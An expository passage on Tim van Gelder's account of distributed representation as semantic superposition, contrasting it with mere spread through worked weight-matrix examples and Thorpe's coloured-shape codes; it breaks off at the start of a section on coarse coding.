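# Van Gelder's definition of superposed representation and how it differs from distributed coding

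## What "distributed representation" meant before van Gelder

Distributed representation is a term from connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that tries to explain mental abilities with artificial neural networks. In its loosest sense, it means that a network represents a thing, such as a word or a face, through the joint state of many of its parts, with no single part reserved for that thing. Connectionists and their critics had been using the term in several senses when, around 1990, the philosopher Tim van Gelder tried to settle its meaning. He argued that the loose sense misses the essential feature, which is that the same parts represent many things. He called this property superposition.

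### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of simple processing elements, the units, and connections that carry activity from one unit to another. At any moment each unit has an activation, a number that gives its current level of activity. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly the sending unit affects the receiving one: a positive weight excites, a negative weight inhibits. The receiving unit multiplies each sender's activation by the weight on the connection, adds up the products, and puts the total through a fixed function *f*, which may squeeze it into the range from 0 to 1 or return 0 when the total falls short of a threshold:

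*a*ⱼ = *f*( Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ )

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of sender *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*. Suppose two senders with activations 1 and 0.5 reach a unit over weights of 0.8 and −0.6. The total is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and *f* turns that into the unit's own activation. Since the units all compute much the same function, what a network can do depends mainly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* notes at the outset.

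Input units receive the data, output units deliver the result, and hidden units lie in between. The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them. For example, a network that sorts pictures of faces into male and female has one input unit for the brightness of each pixel and one output unit for each category. For each face, the training procedure compares the output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. Backpropagation is the most widely used method for calculating those shifts. After many repetitions, the network may be able to classify faces that were not in its training set.

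Representations in a network can be looked for in both the pattern of activations at a given moment and the weights. Activations change with every input, while weights stay fixed once training stops. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known critics of connectionism, describe the weights in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) as a network's only form of memory. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs. After about 200 rounds, it had learned to produce them for all 460 verbs in its main training set, using the same set of weights for every verb.

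### What it means for a state to represent something

Cognitive scientists explain how a person or machine performs a task by supposing that something inside the system stands for something else, usually outside it. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes a representation as, roughly, an internal entity that is about another entity. Its content is the thing it is about, which may be a word, a face or a learned association. The resource is the thing that does the representing. In a network, the resource is a set of units or weights, and each unit or weight is one of its parts.

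In the early models, the designer decided what each unit represented. A well-known network for the Necker cube, the line drawing that flips between two readings in depth, had a unit for each visual feature of each reading. Units for rival features inhibited each other and units for features of the same reading excited each other, so the network settled into one reading or the other. A label beside each unit named the feature it stood for. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that changing every label would not affect the network's activity.

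Researchers have to analyze a trained network to find out what, if anything, its hidden units represent. The standard early example is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into speech sounds. Analysis showed that it had learned to distinguish consonants from vowels, and that each category had a characteristic pattern of activity across all the hidden units rather than a unit of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connectionist training methods naturally produce patterns of this kind.

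### The 1986 definition

*Distributed Representations* (1986), a chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, fixed the vocabulary. It appeared in the two-volume work that gave connectionism its other name, parallel distributed processing (PDP). They began with the simplest scheme, one computing element for each entity, and called it a local representation. Such a network is easy to build and understand because its physical layout mirrors the knowledge in it. They recommended a different scheme, in which a whole pattern of activity across many elements stands for each entity, and every element helps to represent many entities.

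This definition combines two properties. The first is spread, meaning that each content is represented by many units, and the second is sharing, meaning that each unit is used to represent many contents. A code can have either without the other. Suppose there are twelve units and four words to represent. If each word has three units of its own, which always switch on together, the code has spread but no sharing. If a single unit represents all four words, at activity levels of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the code has sharing but no spread. The code has both properties only when each word has its own pattern over all twelve units.

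The chapter's main arguments for distributed representation draw on the sharing of units. In one example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, which changes the weights on connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" is a similar pattern over the same units, the change also alters the effects of the gorilla pattern. The network then becomes more likely to represent gorillas as liking onions, without anyone programming the generalisation. If gorillas had a separate block of units, however large, learning about chimpanzees would not affect them. The generalisation also depends on the patterns being similar. If the designer keeps all the items on the same units but chooses orthogonal patterns, which do not interfere with one another, the network no longer generalises automatically.

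Sharing also explains how a network can learn a new concept without new hardware. In a local scheme, the system must find a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Hinton and colleagues calculated that in a network of a million units, each randomly connected to ten thousand others, the chance that at least one unit connects to six particular others is about one in a million. In a distributed scheme, the network stores the new item by slightly changing many weights to make a new pattern stable. These changes all help the intended pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. A pattern that is not currently active exists nowhere in the network, and because every connection helps store many patterns, a given memory has no single location.

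That last remark is about weights, whereas the definition mentions only patterns of activity over computing elements. Hinton and colleagues plainly thought of stored knowledge as distributed too, but their definition does not cover it.

Spreading a representation over many units can by itself make it resistant to damage. If many units represent a face and none of them is crucial, losing a few does little harm. Van Gelder later called any representation that takes up many parts of the resource "extended", and he noticed that extended representations are not always more resistant to damage. Writing the number N in a computer as a string of N bits instead of in ordinary binary uses far more of the machine but is no more reliable, because every bit still counts. Copying a manuscript many times does protect the text, without any sharing of resources between representations.

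### Why the ambiguity mattered

Other writers adopted only one half of the 1986 definition or the other. Ronald Rosenfeld and David Touretzky (1988) defined distributed schemes as those that represent each entity by a pattern of activity over many units, which requires only that the representation be spread out. Brain researchers had an older contrast in mind. Feldman's *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) described the traditional proposals as two extremes: one neuron for each concept, or a fully distributed memory modeled on a hologram, in which every region holds information about the whole scene. Three years later, Feldman complained that people were applying "distributed" to everything from the hologram to a model in which two units help to code a concept, and concluded that the term "has lost its usefulness".

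By 1988, the looseness of the term "distributed representation" mattered because a major argument depended on it. Classical cognitive science held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols, much as in a digital computer. Some connectionists took a network to be the machinery on which a symbolic mind runs, while others thought networks replaced symbols altogether. Many people treated distributed representation as what set connectionism apart, so much of the dispute depended on whether distribution, however defined, was incompatible with symbols.

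Fodor and Pylyshyn thought distribution was irrelevant to the dispute between classicists and connectionists, since both accept that the mind has representations and disagree about their structure. In a classical system, the symbol for "John loves Mary" contains the symbol for "Mary", and mental processes respond to such parts. A rule can, for example, take any expression of the form "P and Q" and write down P. In a connectionist network, activity in the node for "A and B" may cause activity in the node for "A", but the first node does not contain the second. A connectionist might answer that distributed nodes do have parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that a node realised jointly by many neurons can still lack constituents, because the units that make it up need not mean anything by themselves.

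They also considered distribution over microfeatures, in which the concept CUP corresponds to a set of finer features such as having a handle. These elements do have contents of their own. But they argued that "has a handle" is part of the definition of a cup, not part of the symbol CUP in the way "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". They concluded that the choice between local and distributed codes would usually be "of little consequence" for their purposes.

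Anyone who rested the case against symbols on spread alone had no good answer to their argument, because a representation can extend over many units and have no internal grammar. They said much less about sharing. They noticed that sets of microfeatures overlap, so that one feature can belong to many concepts, but they discussed the overlap only to deny that it amounts to constituent structure. They did not ask whether a code in which the same resource carries many contents might differ from a symbolic one for some other reason.

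Many representations not associated with connectionism also count as distributed by the usual tests. Classical theorists, for example, understand mental images as extending over a wide area of cortex. The textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, on the LibreTexts site, uses this example to show that spread does not distinguish connectionist representations from symbolic ones.

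Van Gelder gave a neater counterexample to the 1986 definition in his contribution to *Philosophy and Connectionist Theory* (1991), edited by William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Rumelhart. An ordinary pocket calculator stores a number as a string of bits in a register. With four bits, 5 is 0101, 6 is 0110 and 7 is 0111. Each number is a pattern over all four locations, and each location helps to represent many numbers in the course of a calculation. The calculator therefore meets both conditions of the definition, yet hardly anybody would call its numbers distributed in an interesting sense.

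Hinton and colleagues could have accepted this result, because they were contrasting distributed representations with one-unit-per-entity networks, not with digital computers. They had warned readers against treating distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes such as production systems, which run on if-then rules. They preferred to see distribution as a way of implementing those schemes that brings some useful properties. The calculator is a problem only for someone who wants distribution to mark off a different kind of mind, as van Gelder did. He was looking for a form of representation that could play the role in a rival theory that the symbol played in the computational theory of mind, and a definition that included the calculator was no use to him. He concluded that either there was no interesting category here or the definition had missed its essence, and took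 the latter as his working hypothesis.

### Van Gelder's writings on distribution

He had begun this work in his doctoral thesis at the University of Pittsburgh, *Distributed Representation* (1989). In it he set out to show that the many things researchers called distributed form one natural kind, to define that kind rigorously and give it a mathematical framework, and to argue that it is incompatible with both symbols and images. In 1990 he published a shorter paper on the claim likely to be most controversial, that genuinely distributed networks can neither be symbol systems nor implement them.

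Van Gelder called his 1991 chapter, "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?", an exploratory overview. In it he tried to disentangle the themes associated with the word "distributed", including spread and patterns of activity, and then argued that superposition is the one to keep. In a 1992 paper in *Connection Science*, he set out to define the various notions of distribution by how the represented items correspond to the resources that represent them.

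Van Gelder then turned to the dynamical approach to cognition, which studies how the state of a cognitive system changes over time, and edited *Mind as Motion* (1995), a collection on the subject, with Robert Port. He returned to distributed representation in *Distributed vs. local representation*, an entry for an MIT encyclopedia of cognitive science. There he described the approach of his 1992 paper and then wrote that it "may be misguided", since the essence of distributed representation might be some other property.

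The word "distributed" still had no settled meaning in 2000. *The many ways to distribute distributed representations*, a brief report from that year, opens with the observation in its title and concludes that general statements about how well distributed models work have little value.

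## Van Gelder's criterion, step by step

Van Gelder proposed that a representation is distributed when the resources that represent one content also represent others. In the abstract of his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, he named this property semantic superposition and explained it as "multiple contents represented over the same space". It can occur in a network's activations or its weights. His examples, in a passage from the 1991 chapter that LibreTexts reproduces, were "different items stored as patterns of activity over the same set of units" and many associations in one set of weights.

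Van Gelder was confident that this property correctly identified distributed representations. He wrote that it was strict enough to exclude very many kinds of representation, yet included nearly all the standard cases of distribution from brain research, psychology, connectionism and optics.

In *Distributed Memory, Coupling, and History*, Sutton applied the distinction between spread and sharing to memory traces, which are whatever experiences leave behind in a system. Extended traces may not be superposed, and Sutton took the condition for superposition from the philosopher Andy Clark. Clark wrote in *Associative Engines* (1993) that two representations are fully superposed when the resources for item 1 are "coextensive with those used to represent item 2". In *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), Clark also used superposition to defend connectionism as a distinct approach.

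"Coextensive" means that the two sets of resources have exactly the same members. Let R(A) be the set of parts that help to represent content A, and R(B) the set that help to represent content B. Then:

- if R(A) and R(B) have no member in common, A and B are not superposed;
- if they have some members in common but are not identical, A and B are partially superposed;
- if R(A) = R(B), A and B are fully superposed.

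Whether A is extended depends only on how many members R(A) has.

According to the thesis's abstract, its mathematical framework covers many standard cases of distribution and shows their similarities and differences. In terms of the 1992 paper's correspondences between items and resources, a local code gives each item its own resource, an extended code gives each item several resources, and a superposed code uses the same resources for several items.

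The abstract also has a geometrical version of the idea. The state of a resource is a point in a space with one dimension for each part, so the state of eight weights is a point in eight dimensions. Van Gelder held that in a distributed scheme, a single point represents many contents simultaneously. Requiring simultaneous representation makes the criterion stricter than the comparison of sets.

### Applying the criterion to a code

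The first step in applying the criterion is to choose the resource, either a set of units or a set of weights, and decide what counts as one part of it. The same network can give different results for different resources. For example, a network that names pictures may have one output unit for each name, which is a local code, while the same earlier weights are used for every name.

The next step is to list the contents that the code can represent. Suppose a unit responds to handles. If the list consists of visual features, the unit represents one content, but if it consists of objects such as cups, jugs and buckets, the unit represents at least three. The same code can therefore be local relative to one list and superposed relative to another, so a claim of superposition needs to specify the list.

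Then comes the work of finding out which parts help to represent which contents. A dependence table, with a row for each part and a column for each content, is a convenient way to record the results. The last step is to compare the columns. Here are three codes for the words "cat" and "dog" over four units:

| Unit | Separate: cat | Separate: dog | Partial: cat | Partial: dog | Full: cat | Full: dog |
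|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |

All three codes are extended because each word uses two or more units. Only the codes with partial or full overlap are superposed.

Filling in the table is the hard part, because we must first know what it takes for a part to help represent something. Stich (1994) described superposed storage in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book. When a network has learned to recognise many different patterns, he wrote, many of its units and weights often play a role in recognising many of those patterns. But he also complained that Clark never explained what he meant by "representation". That leaves open which features of the network represent anything, when in training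 they start to do so, whether they can do so to a greater or lesser degree, and when a network misrepresents a pattern.

His complaint applies to the table because a part can play a causal role in recognizing a word without helping to represent it. For example, a connection that raises the activity of the entire output layer affects the response to every word, much as a power supply does. If the table has a "yes" for every such influence, almost any network will look superposed.

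### Degrees of superposition, and what counts as a part

Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since a code may use some of its resources for all the contents and others for only a few. A simple measure for two contents is the number of parts that serve both, divided by the number that serve at least one. In the table above, this measure is 0 for the separate code, 2/4 for the partial code and 1 for the full code.

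With more than two contents, the overlap can vary from pair to pair, and an average can mislead. Suppose ten animal words share every unit in one half of a layer, and ten tool words share every unit in the other half. Of the 190 pairs of words, 90 use the same units and 100 share none. The average overlap is about 0.47, although no two words overlap partially.

Degree can also mean the number of contents that a resource carries. LibreTexts gives the example of the Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other and the weights store whole patterns, so the network can recover a stored pattern from a fragment of it. LibreTexts puts the network's capacity at around 0.18N distinct memories for N units, or about 18 for 100 units, though other estimates are lower. All the memories are stored in the same weights, so a network with two memories and a network with fifteen can both be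 fully superposed by Clark's test, even though each weight carries far more contents in the second.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the resource. Van Gelder's phrase "the same set of units" can be read loosely, so that two contents are superposed if the same resource, taken as a whole, represents both. This whole-resource reading is too easy to satisfy. If twelve units represent four words in separate blocks of three, the twelve units together represent all four words, so the words would count as superposed. Any two memories in one brain would also count as superposed.

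On a stricter reading, every part of the resource helps to represent every content. This reading excludes the blocks of three, but it may be too strict for large networks, where a few idle units would be enough to disqualify a representation. Clark's test avoids both problems by comparing only the parts that each content uses, so the resource can have other parts that neither content uses.

Even a single weight can be divided into parts. An engineer could store two items in a weight of 0.37, with the 3 representing one item and the 7 representing the other. The items share a part if we count weights as the parts, but not if we count digits. In the superposed memory described below, one weight is 0.75 because one item contributed 0.5 and another 0.25, and none of its digits belongs to either item.

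### A memory made of changes to weights

The model of superposed storage that best fits Van Gelder's criterion predates it. McClelland and Rumelhart (1985), in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, tried to resolve a disagreement among psychologists. In some experiments, people who had learned to sort patterns into categories classified a category's prototype more accurately than the examples they had studied, which suggested that memory extracts a summary and gives little weight to individual cases. In other experiments, performance was very sensitive to the particular examples, which suggested that memory keeps a record of each experience and draws on many records at once. McClelland and Rumelhart objected that separate records seemed to require unlimited storage and a way to search it.

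Their model consists of modules, and within a module every unit connects to every other. Activations range from −1 to +1. A pattern of input arrives from outside, and the units excite and inhibit one another for 50 short cycles until their activity settles. The weights change only after this. The learning rule adjusts them to reduce the difference between the input each unit receives from outside the module and the input it receives from the other units inside it. As a result, when part of the pattern appears again, the connections tend to fill in the rest.

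The memory trace of an event is the whole set of these weight changes, and the model keeps no copy of the pattern. McClelland and Rumelhart described each trace as distributed over many connections, and each connection as taking part in many traces. This applies the 1986 definition of distribution to weights.

The rival models also derive general knowledge by combining traces of particular experiences, but they keep the traces separate until retrieval. These traces are not superposed, because each has its own part of the store. McClelland and Rumelhart combined the traces at storage, so that memory contains only the composite. Both kinds of model can favour prototypes, so behaviour alone may not reveal the difference. Whether a memory meets van Gelder's criterion depends on how it is built, and its behaviour is only indirect evidence of that.

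### Two associations in eight weights

A very small memory makes it possible to follow every weight. Four input units connect to two output units, which gives eight weights, and each output unit simply adds up its weighted inputs. Unlike McClelland and Rumelhart's modules, this network runs in one direction and settles at once, but its traces are likewise changes to weights. It has to store two associations:

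- Item 1 pairs the input x₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 with the output y₁ = (1, 1).
- Item 2 pairs the input x₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 with the output y₂ = (0.5, −0.5).

For each connection, the trace of an item is the item's output value multiplied by its input value. The whole array of products is written yxᵀ. Item 1 adds 0.5 to all eight weights. Item 2 adds 0.25 to four of them and subtracts 0.25 from the other four. The finished memory, W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ, has one row for each output unit and one column for each input unit:

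```
0.75  0.25  0.75  0.25
0.25  0.75  0.25  0.75
```

These eight numbers are the single point that van Gelder had in mind, and both associations can be recovered from it. With x₁ as input, each output unit receives half the sum of its row, which is 1, so the output is (1, 1). With x₂ as input, the signs alternate, so the upper row gives (0.75 − 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.5 and the lower row gives −0.5. Both recalls are exact because the two inputs are orthogonal, meaning that the products of their corresponding entries sum to zero. Each item's trace therefore contributes nothing when the input is the other item's.

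Deleting the first weight, the 0.75 that connects input unit 1 to output unit 1, changes recall of item 1 from (1, 1) to (0.625, 1) and recall of item 2 from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.125, −0.5). The deletion damages both memories by the same amount, 0.375.

The result is different if each item has its own input unit. Let item 1 have the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and item 2 the input (0, 1, 0, 0), with the same outputs as before. The rows of the weight matrix are then (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0, 0). Removing the first weight changes recall of item 1 from (1, 1) to (0, 1), but recall of item 2 stays at (0.5, −0.5).

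The dependence table below covers both memories, with numbers in place of "yes". Each number is the size of the error in an item's recall after deleting one weight.

| Deleted weight | Overlapping inputs: item 1 | Overlapping inputs: item 2 | Separate inputs: item 1 | Separate inputs: item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
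| Input 3 to output 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 to output 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input 3 to output 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 4 to output 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

With overlapping inputs, every weight matters to both items, so the memory is fully superposed even on the every-part reading. With separate inputs, each item depends on two weights that the other item doesn't depend on, so both items are extended but not superposed.

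Sharing distorts recall once the inputs stop being orthogonal. Suppose the overlapping memory stores a third item by the same method, pairing x₃ = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 with the output (0, 1). The new input partly resembles both of the old ones, so recall of item 1 becomes (1, 1.5) and recall of item 2 becomes (0.5, 0). Recall of item 3 is also wrong, at (0.75, 1.25). An error-correcting rule like McClelland and Rumelhart's can remove these distortions if training cycles through the three items repeatedly. But four input units allow at most four linearly independent patterns, so no set of weights can match five or more inputs to arbitrary outputs.

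People worried about such interference long before artificial networks existed. Sutton found something very like superposed storage in Descartes's *Treatise on Man*, in which a fluid called animal spirits flows through the pores of the brain and bends its filaments, so that the same pattern of flow forms more easily the next time. Descartes wrote that several figures usually leave their marks in the same region, and that the spirits then take on a combined impression of them all. The English critic Joseph Glanvill objected that memories of this kind would cross and destroy one another. Sutton wanted to show that distributed memory is an abstract scheme that a physical system other than a neural network could realise. Van Gelder's definition allows for this, because it requires a resource with parts, but the parts need not be units or weights.

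### Equipotentiality

The every-part reading is easy to confuse with a stronger property, equipotentiality. The psychologist Karl Lashley, who searched for memory traces in the brains of rats, used this word for the capacity of any part of a brain region to do the work of the whole region. The standard physical example is the hologram. According to the course handout *Pribram's Holonomic Theory of Memory*, half or even a quarter of a broken hologram still reproduces the whole image, though each break makes the image less clear.

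On the every-part reading, each part contributes to every content. Equipotentiality requires that each part, or at least each reasonably large fragment, be able to produce every content without the rest. The eight-weight memory satisfies the every-part reading but is not equipotential.

If we keep only the connections from input units 1 and 2, x₁ gives the output (0.5, 0.5) and x₂ gives (0.25, −0.25). These are the correct outputs at half strength, so this half of the memory behaves like a piece of a hologram. But if we keep only the connections from input units 1 and 3, both inputs give (0.75, 0.25). The inputs differ only at units 2 and 4, so this half cannot tell them apart. Its four weights reproduce neither memory, even though each weight contributed to both in the intact network.

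Equipotentiality does not imply superposition. Each copy of a manuscript can stand in for all the others, but it has no part in common with the copies of a different text. Van Gelder discussed equipotentiality under its own heading in *Distributed vs. local representation*, which fits treating the two as separate properties.

### What was written into a weight and what it does now

The numbers in the example were convenient, because every weight to which both items contributed also turned out to matter to both. A small change separates the two. Keep the overlapping inputs and item 1 as they were, and change the output of item 2 to y₂ = (1, −1). Item 2 now adds 0.5 to four weights and subtracts 0.5 from the other four. Item 1 has already added 0.5 to all of them, so the finished memory is:

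```
1  0  1  0
0  1  0  1
```

Recall is still exact for both items, but four of the eight weights are zero because the traces the two items left in them cancelled out. Deleting those four weights changes nothing.

An item can also depend on a weight to which it never contributed. If the output of item 2 is changed to y₂ = (0, −0.5), item 2 contributes nothing to the weights into output unit 1. Those four weights are now all 0.5 and come entirely from item 1. Deleting the first of them still changes recall of item 2 from (0, −0.5) to (−0.25, −0.5), because the four contributions to output unit 1 had summed to exactly 0.

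In this simple memory, storing an item with input x and output y changes the weight from input unit j to output unit i by yᵢxⱼ. Deleting that weight, whose current value is wᵢⱼ, changes recall of the item by wᵢⱼxⱼ. The size of an item's trace in a weight therefore depends only on that item, while the effect of deleting the weight depends on the sum of all the items' traces in it.

Another way to test a weight's present role is to change its value instead of deleting it. In the memory with four zeros, raising the weight from input unit 2 to output unit 1 from 0 to 1 changes recall of item 1 to (1.5, 1) and recall of item 2 to (0.5, −1), both of which are wrong. One could reasonably say that the zero helped to represent both items by being zero. Similarly, a unit that stays off for "cat" may matter because it is off. An analyst who deletes parts will find no dependence in such cases, and ablation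 in trained networks has the same limitation.

Van Gelder's criterion concerns what a resource represents, so whether a set of weights meets it should depend on what each weight now represents. A weight's history shows only how it got its value. McClelland and Rumelhart's claim about superimposed traces is about that history. They define a trace as a change to the weights, and their learning rule adds every such change to the same set of weights. This alone does not establish that each weight now helps to represent each event.

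The memory with four zeros still passes Clark's test whether we count by history or by deletion, because the two items have the same set of weights either way. All eight weights belong to both items by history, while by deletion four belong to both and four to neither. The choice changes the result only for the every-part reading, which the memory satisfies by history and fails by deletion.

### Many contents in turn, or many at once

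The same set of units can represent several contents in two ways. In scheme-level superposition, the units might represent "cat" at one moment and "dog" at the next. The coding scheme as a whole uses the same units for both, but each state of the units has only one content. In occasion-level superposition, a single state represents several contents at once.

The weight matrix in the example has occasion-level superposition because both associations are present in the same eight numbers, even when there is no input. But the output units normally show only one item at a time. Sutton similarly distinguishes explicit representations, which are passing patterns of activity, from implicit ones, which are the lasting dispositions that learning leaves in the connections. He locates superposition in the implicit representations and describes it, in van Gelder's phrase, as many "representations" in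 one "representing".

Van Gelder needs the occasion-level version to exclude the pocket calculator, his own counterexample to the 1986 definition. Every number uses all four locations of the calculator's register, so the numbers are fully superposed by Clark's test when it is applied to the scheme. The same is true of four words represented by four activity levels of a single unit. The thesis abstract excludes both cases because it requires one state to represent many contents simultaneously. A register that holds 5 does not also hold 6, and a unit at one activity level stands for only one word.

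This strictness causes a problem for van Gelder's first example of superposition, in which different items are stored as patterns of activity over the same units. A typical hidden layer has only one of its patterns at any moment, so if simultaneity is essential, its activations fail the criterion for the same reason as the calculator's register. One way out is to stress the word "stored". The patterns that a network can produce, but is not producing now, exist only as dispositions in its weights, and the weights carry all of them at once. By contrast, a register that holds 5 stores no disposition to produce 6. This reading saves the example by moving the superposition from the units to the weights. A claim that a layer's activations are superposed in van Gelder's sense still requires evidence that single states of the layer have several contents.

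Activations can also have occasion-level superposition, but it is harder to achieve without confusion. Suppose four words have these patterns over four units: cat (1, 1, 0, 0), dog (0, 0, 1, 1), pig (1, 0, 1, 0) and hen (0, 1, 0, 1). If "cat" and "dog" are active together, the state is (1, 1, 1, 1). "Pig" and "hen" together produce the same state, so the pattern doesn't determine which pair is active. The weight matrix avoids this problem because the user supplies an input that picks out one of the stored associations.

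Psychologists call the ambiguous blend the superposition catastrophe. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) offers it as one reason some neurons in the cortex respond so selectively. The experimenters trained a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into the units that produced it, to hold several words at once over the same set of units. The network learned local codes for letters and words, and it learned more of them when it had to hold more words together. The two kinds of superposition can therefore conflict. Having to hold several contents in one state led the network to give individual contents their own units, which reduces the sharing of units across the scheme.

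## Sorting local, coarse and other codes by the criterion

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised four small codes to show what lies between a purely local code and a fully distributed one. They are good test cases for van Gelder's criterion because all four represent the same sixteen objects, four shapes in each of four colours, using neurons that are either on or off. Olah (2023) revisited them in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, for researchers who study trained networks, and sorted them by composition and superposition, though he used "superposition" in a different sense from van Gelder's.

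### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In a dependence table for these codes, a neuron helps to represent an object if switching that neuron alone, from on to off or from off to on, produces a state that no longer represents the object. The test includes neurons that are off because they can matter too, as in Thorpe's densest code, where one object is represented by the pattern in which every neuron is off.

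The local code has sixteen neurons, one for each combination of shape and colour. Switching off the red-triangle neuron removes the red triangle, and switching on the blue-square neuron adds a blue square without changing the other objects. Each object depends on one neuron that it shares with no other object, so the code is neither extended nor superposed. Any set of the neurons can be active together, so the code can represent many objects at once, but this is not enough for superposition in van Gelder's sense if each object is represented by a separate part.

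Even this verdict can change if the list of contents changes. Four of the sixteen neurons respond to red objects, so a later neuron that adds up their activity will detect red, and another can detect triangles in the same way. If "red" and "triangle" are on the list, they share the red-triangle neuron, one of the seven that respond to either, and the local code counts as extended and slightly superposed. Olah accepts that a simple readout would detect red here but doubts that the code has a red feature. That doubt seems right, because only the later neuron's weights group those four neurons together.

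The semi-local code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red triangle activates the "red" and "triangle" neurons. The code is local for colours and shapes, but for objects it is extended, because each object uses two neurons, and partially superposed, because some objects share a neuron. For example, a red triangle and a red square use three neurons between them and share one. Of the 120 possible pairs of objects, 48 have a colour or a shape in common and overlap by a third, and the other 72 share no neurons.

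This sharing limits which sets of objects the code can represent. A red triangle and a blue square together activate the same four neurons as a blue triangle and a red square. Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem, and showed that sharing neurons also limits what a later unit can compute when only one object is present. Suppose a unit should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. Each wanted object must push the unit's total input over its threshold, so the two totals must add up to more than twice the threshold. Their sum is the sum of the weights for black, circle, white and triangle. The two unwanted objects use the same four weights in different pairs, so their totals have the same sum, and at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. The local code avoids this problem because the unit needs only a connection from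 each of the neurons for the two wanted objects.

In the semi-distributed code, colour and shape again have separate neurons, but each colour or shape is represented by a combination of neurons. Neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. One way to complete the code uses six neurons. A, B and C represent colour, with green as AB, red as AC, blue as BC and yellow as ABC, and D, E and F represent shape in the same way. Switching any one of the three colour neurons turns green into yellow or into no colour, and it changes the other colours too. All four colours therefore depend on the same three neurons and are fully superposed with one another, although no colour shares a neuron with any shape. Since every object has both a colour and a shape, every object depends on all six neurons, and the sixteen objects are fully superposed as well. The code can represent only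 one object at a time. For example, a green object and a red one together would switch on A, B and C, which is the pattern for yellow.

The dense code needs only four neurons because each of their sixteen on-off patterns stands for a different object. Switching any neuron therefore gives the pattern of another object. All four neurons help to represent every object, so the code passes the criterion even on the every-part reading. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks fit many features into few neurons, describes the maximally dense code as one in which every neuron "plays a necessary role in representing every input".

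Each state of the four neurons still represents only one object. If a red triangle is 0011 and a blue square is 0101, switching on the neurons for both gives 0111, which is the pattern for a third object. Like the pocket calculator's four-bit register, the dense code is fully superposed at the level of the scheme but not on any one occasion.

The criterion also does not distinguish two versions of the dense code when it is applied only to objects. In one version, the first two neurons stand for colour and the last two for shape, so a later unit can easily pick out the red objects. In the other, the sixteen objects are assigned to activity patterns at random, and a later unit usually cannot pick out the red ones. All sixteen objects depend on all four neurons in both versions. The criterion distinguishes the versions only when colours and shapes are also counted as contents, because the first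 version represents colour and shape with separate neurons.

### Codes that are extended and nothing more

The simplest way to give each content many neurons without any sharing is to make copies. Feldman considered this in reply to a standard objection to using one neuron per concept, that neurons die. He estimated that a brain of about a hundred billion neurons loses around a hundred thousand a day. At that rate, a person loses about 2.6 per cent of them in seventy years, so a concept with a single neuron has a 2.6 per cent chance of being lost. Feldman proposed giving each concept three or five dedicated neurons, some distance apart. If the deaths are independent, a concept with three neurons has only about a one in 60,000 chance of losing them all.

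Dedicated copies are extended but not superposed, like the separate code for "cat" and "dog". Definitions that count active neurons misclassify them. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, considered two neurons with identical weights that always respond together. Thorpe had allowed that this might be just a local code with a spare neuron, but anyone who defines a distributed code as one with several active neurons must call it distributed.

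Spratling and Johnson gave another example against classifying codes by counting active units. Suppose a network has one unit for each letter of the alphabet, so that one letter activates one unit and two letters activate two. By the count, the network changes from a local to a distributed code when a second letter arrives, although it works just as before. They concluded that "local" and "distributed" should describe how a network represents a particular stimulus, rather than the network itself. Under Van Gelder's criterion, the classification also depends on what is represented. If the contents are single letters, the code is local however many letters arrive, but if they are pairs of letters, the representations of "AB" and "AC" share the unit for "A" and are partially superposed.

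LibreTexts takes its example of an extended code, mental images, from classical cognitive science. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and his colleagues hold that the brain uses "space on the cortex to represent space in the world". On that view, when someone imagines a house beside a tree, many neurons in one patch of cortex represent the house and many in another patch represent the tree, with no neurons in common.

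A house imagined now and a ship imagined a minute later would presumably occupy much the same cortex. Hinton and colleagues made this point about their own theory, in which two mental images are alternative patterns of activity in one module. Whole images are then superposed at the level of the scheme, like the objects in the dense code, even if the things within each image are not. Calling a mental image "merely extended" is therefore a claim about its parts.

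### Coarse coding

Van Gelder also examined coarse coding, which some connectionists had treated as the meaning of "distributed". Each unit in a coarse code responds to a wide range of stimuli, called its receptive field, and the fields of different units overlap. One active unit locates a stimulus only roughly, but the combination of active units can locate it precisely.

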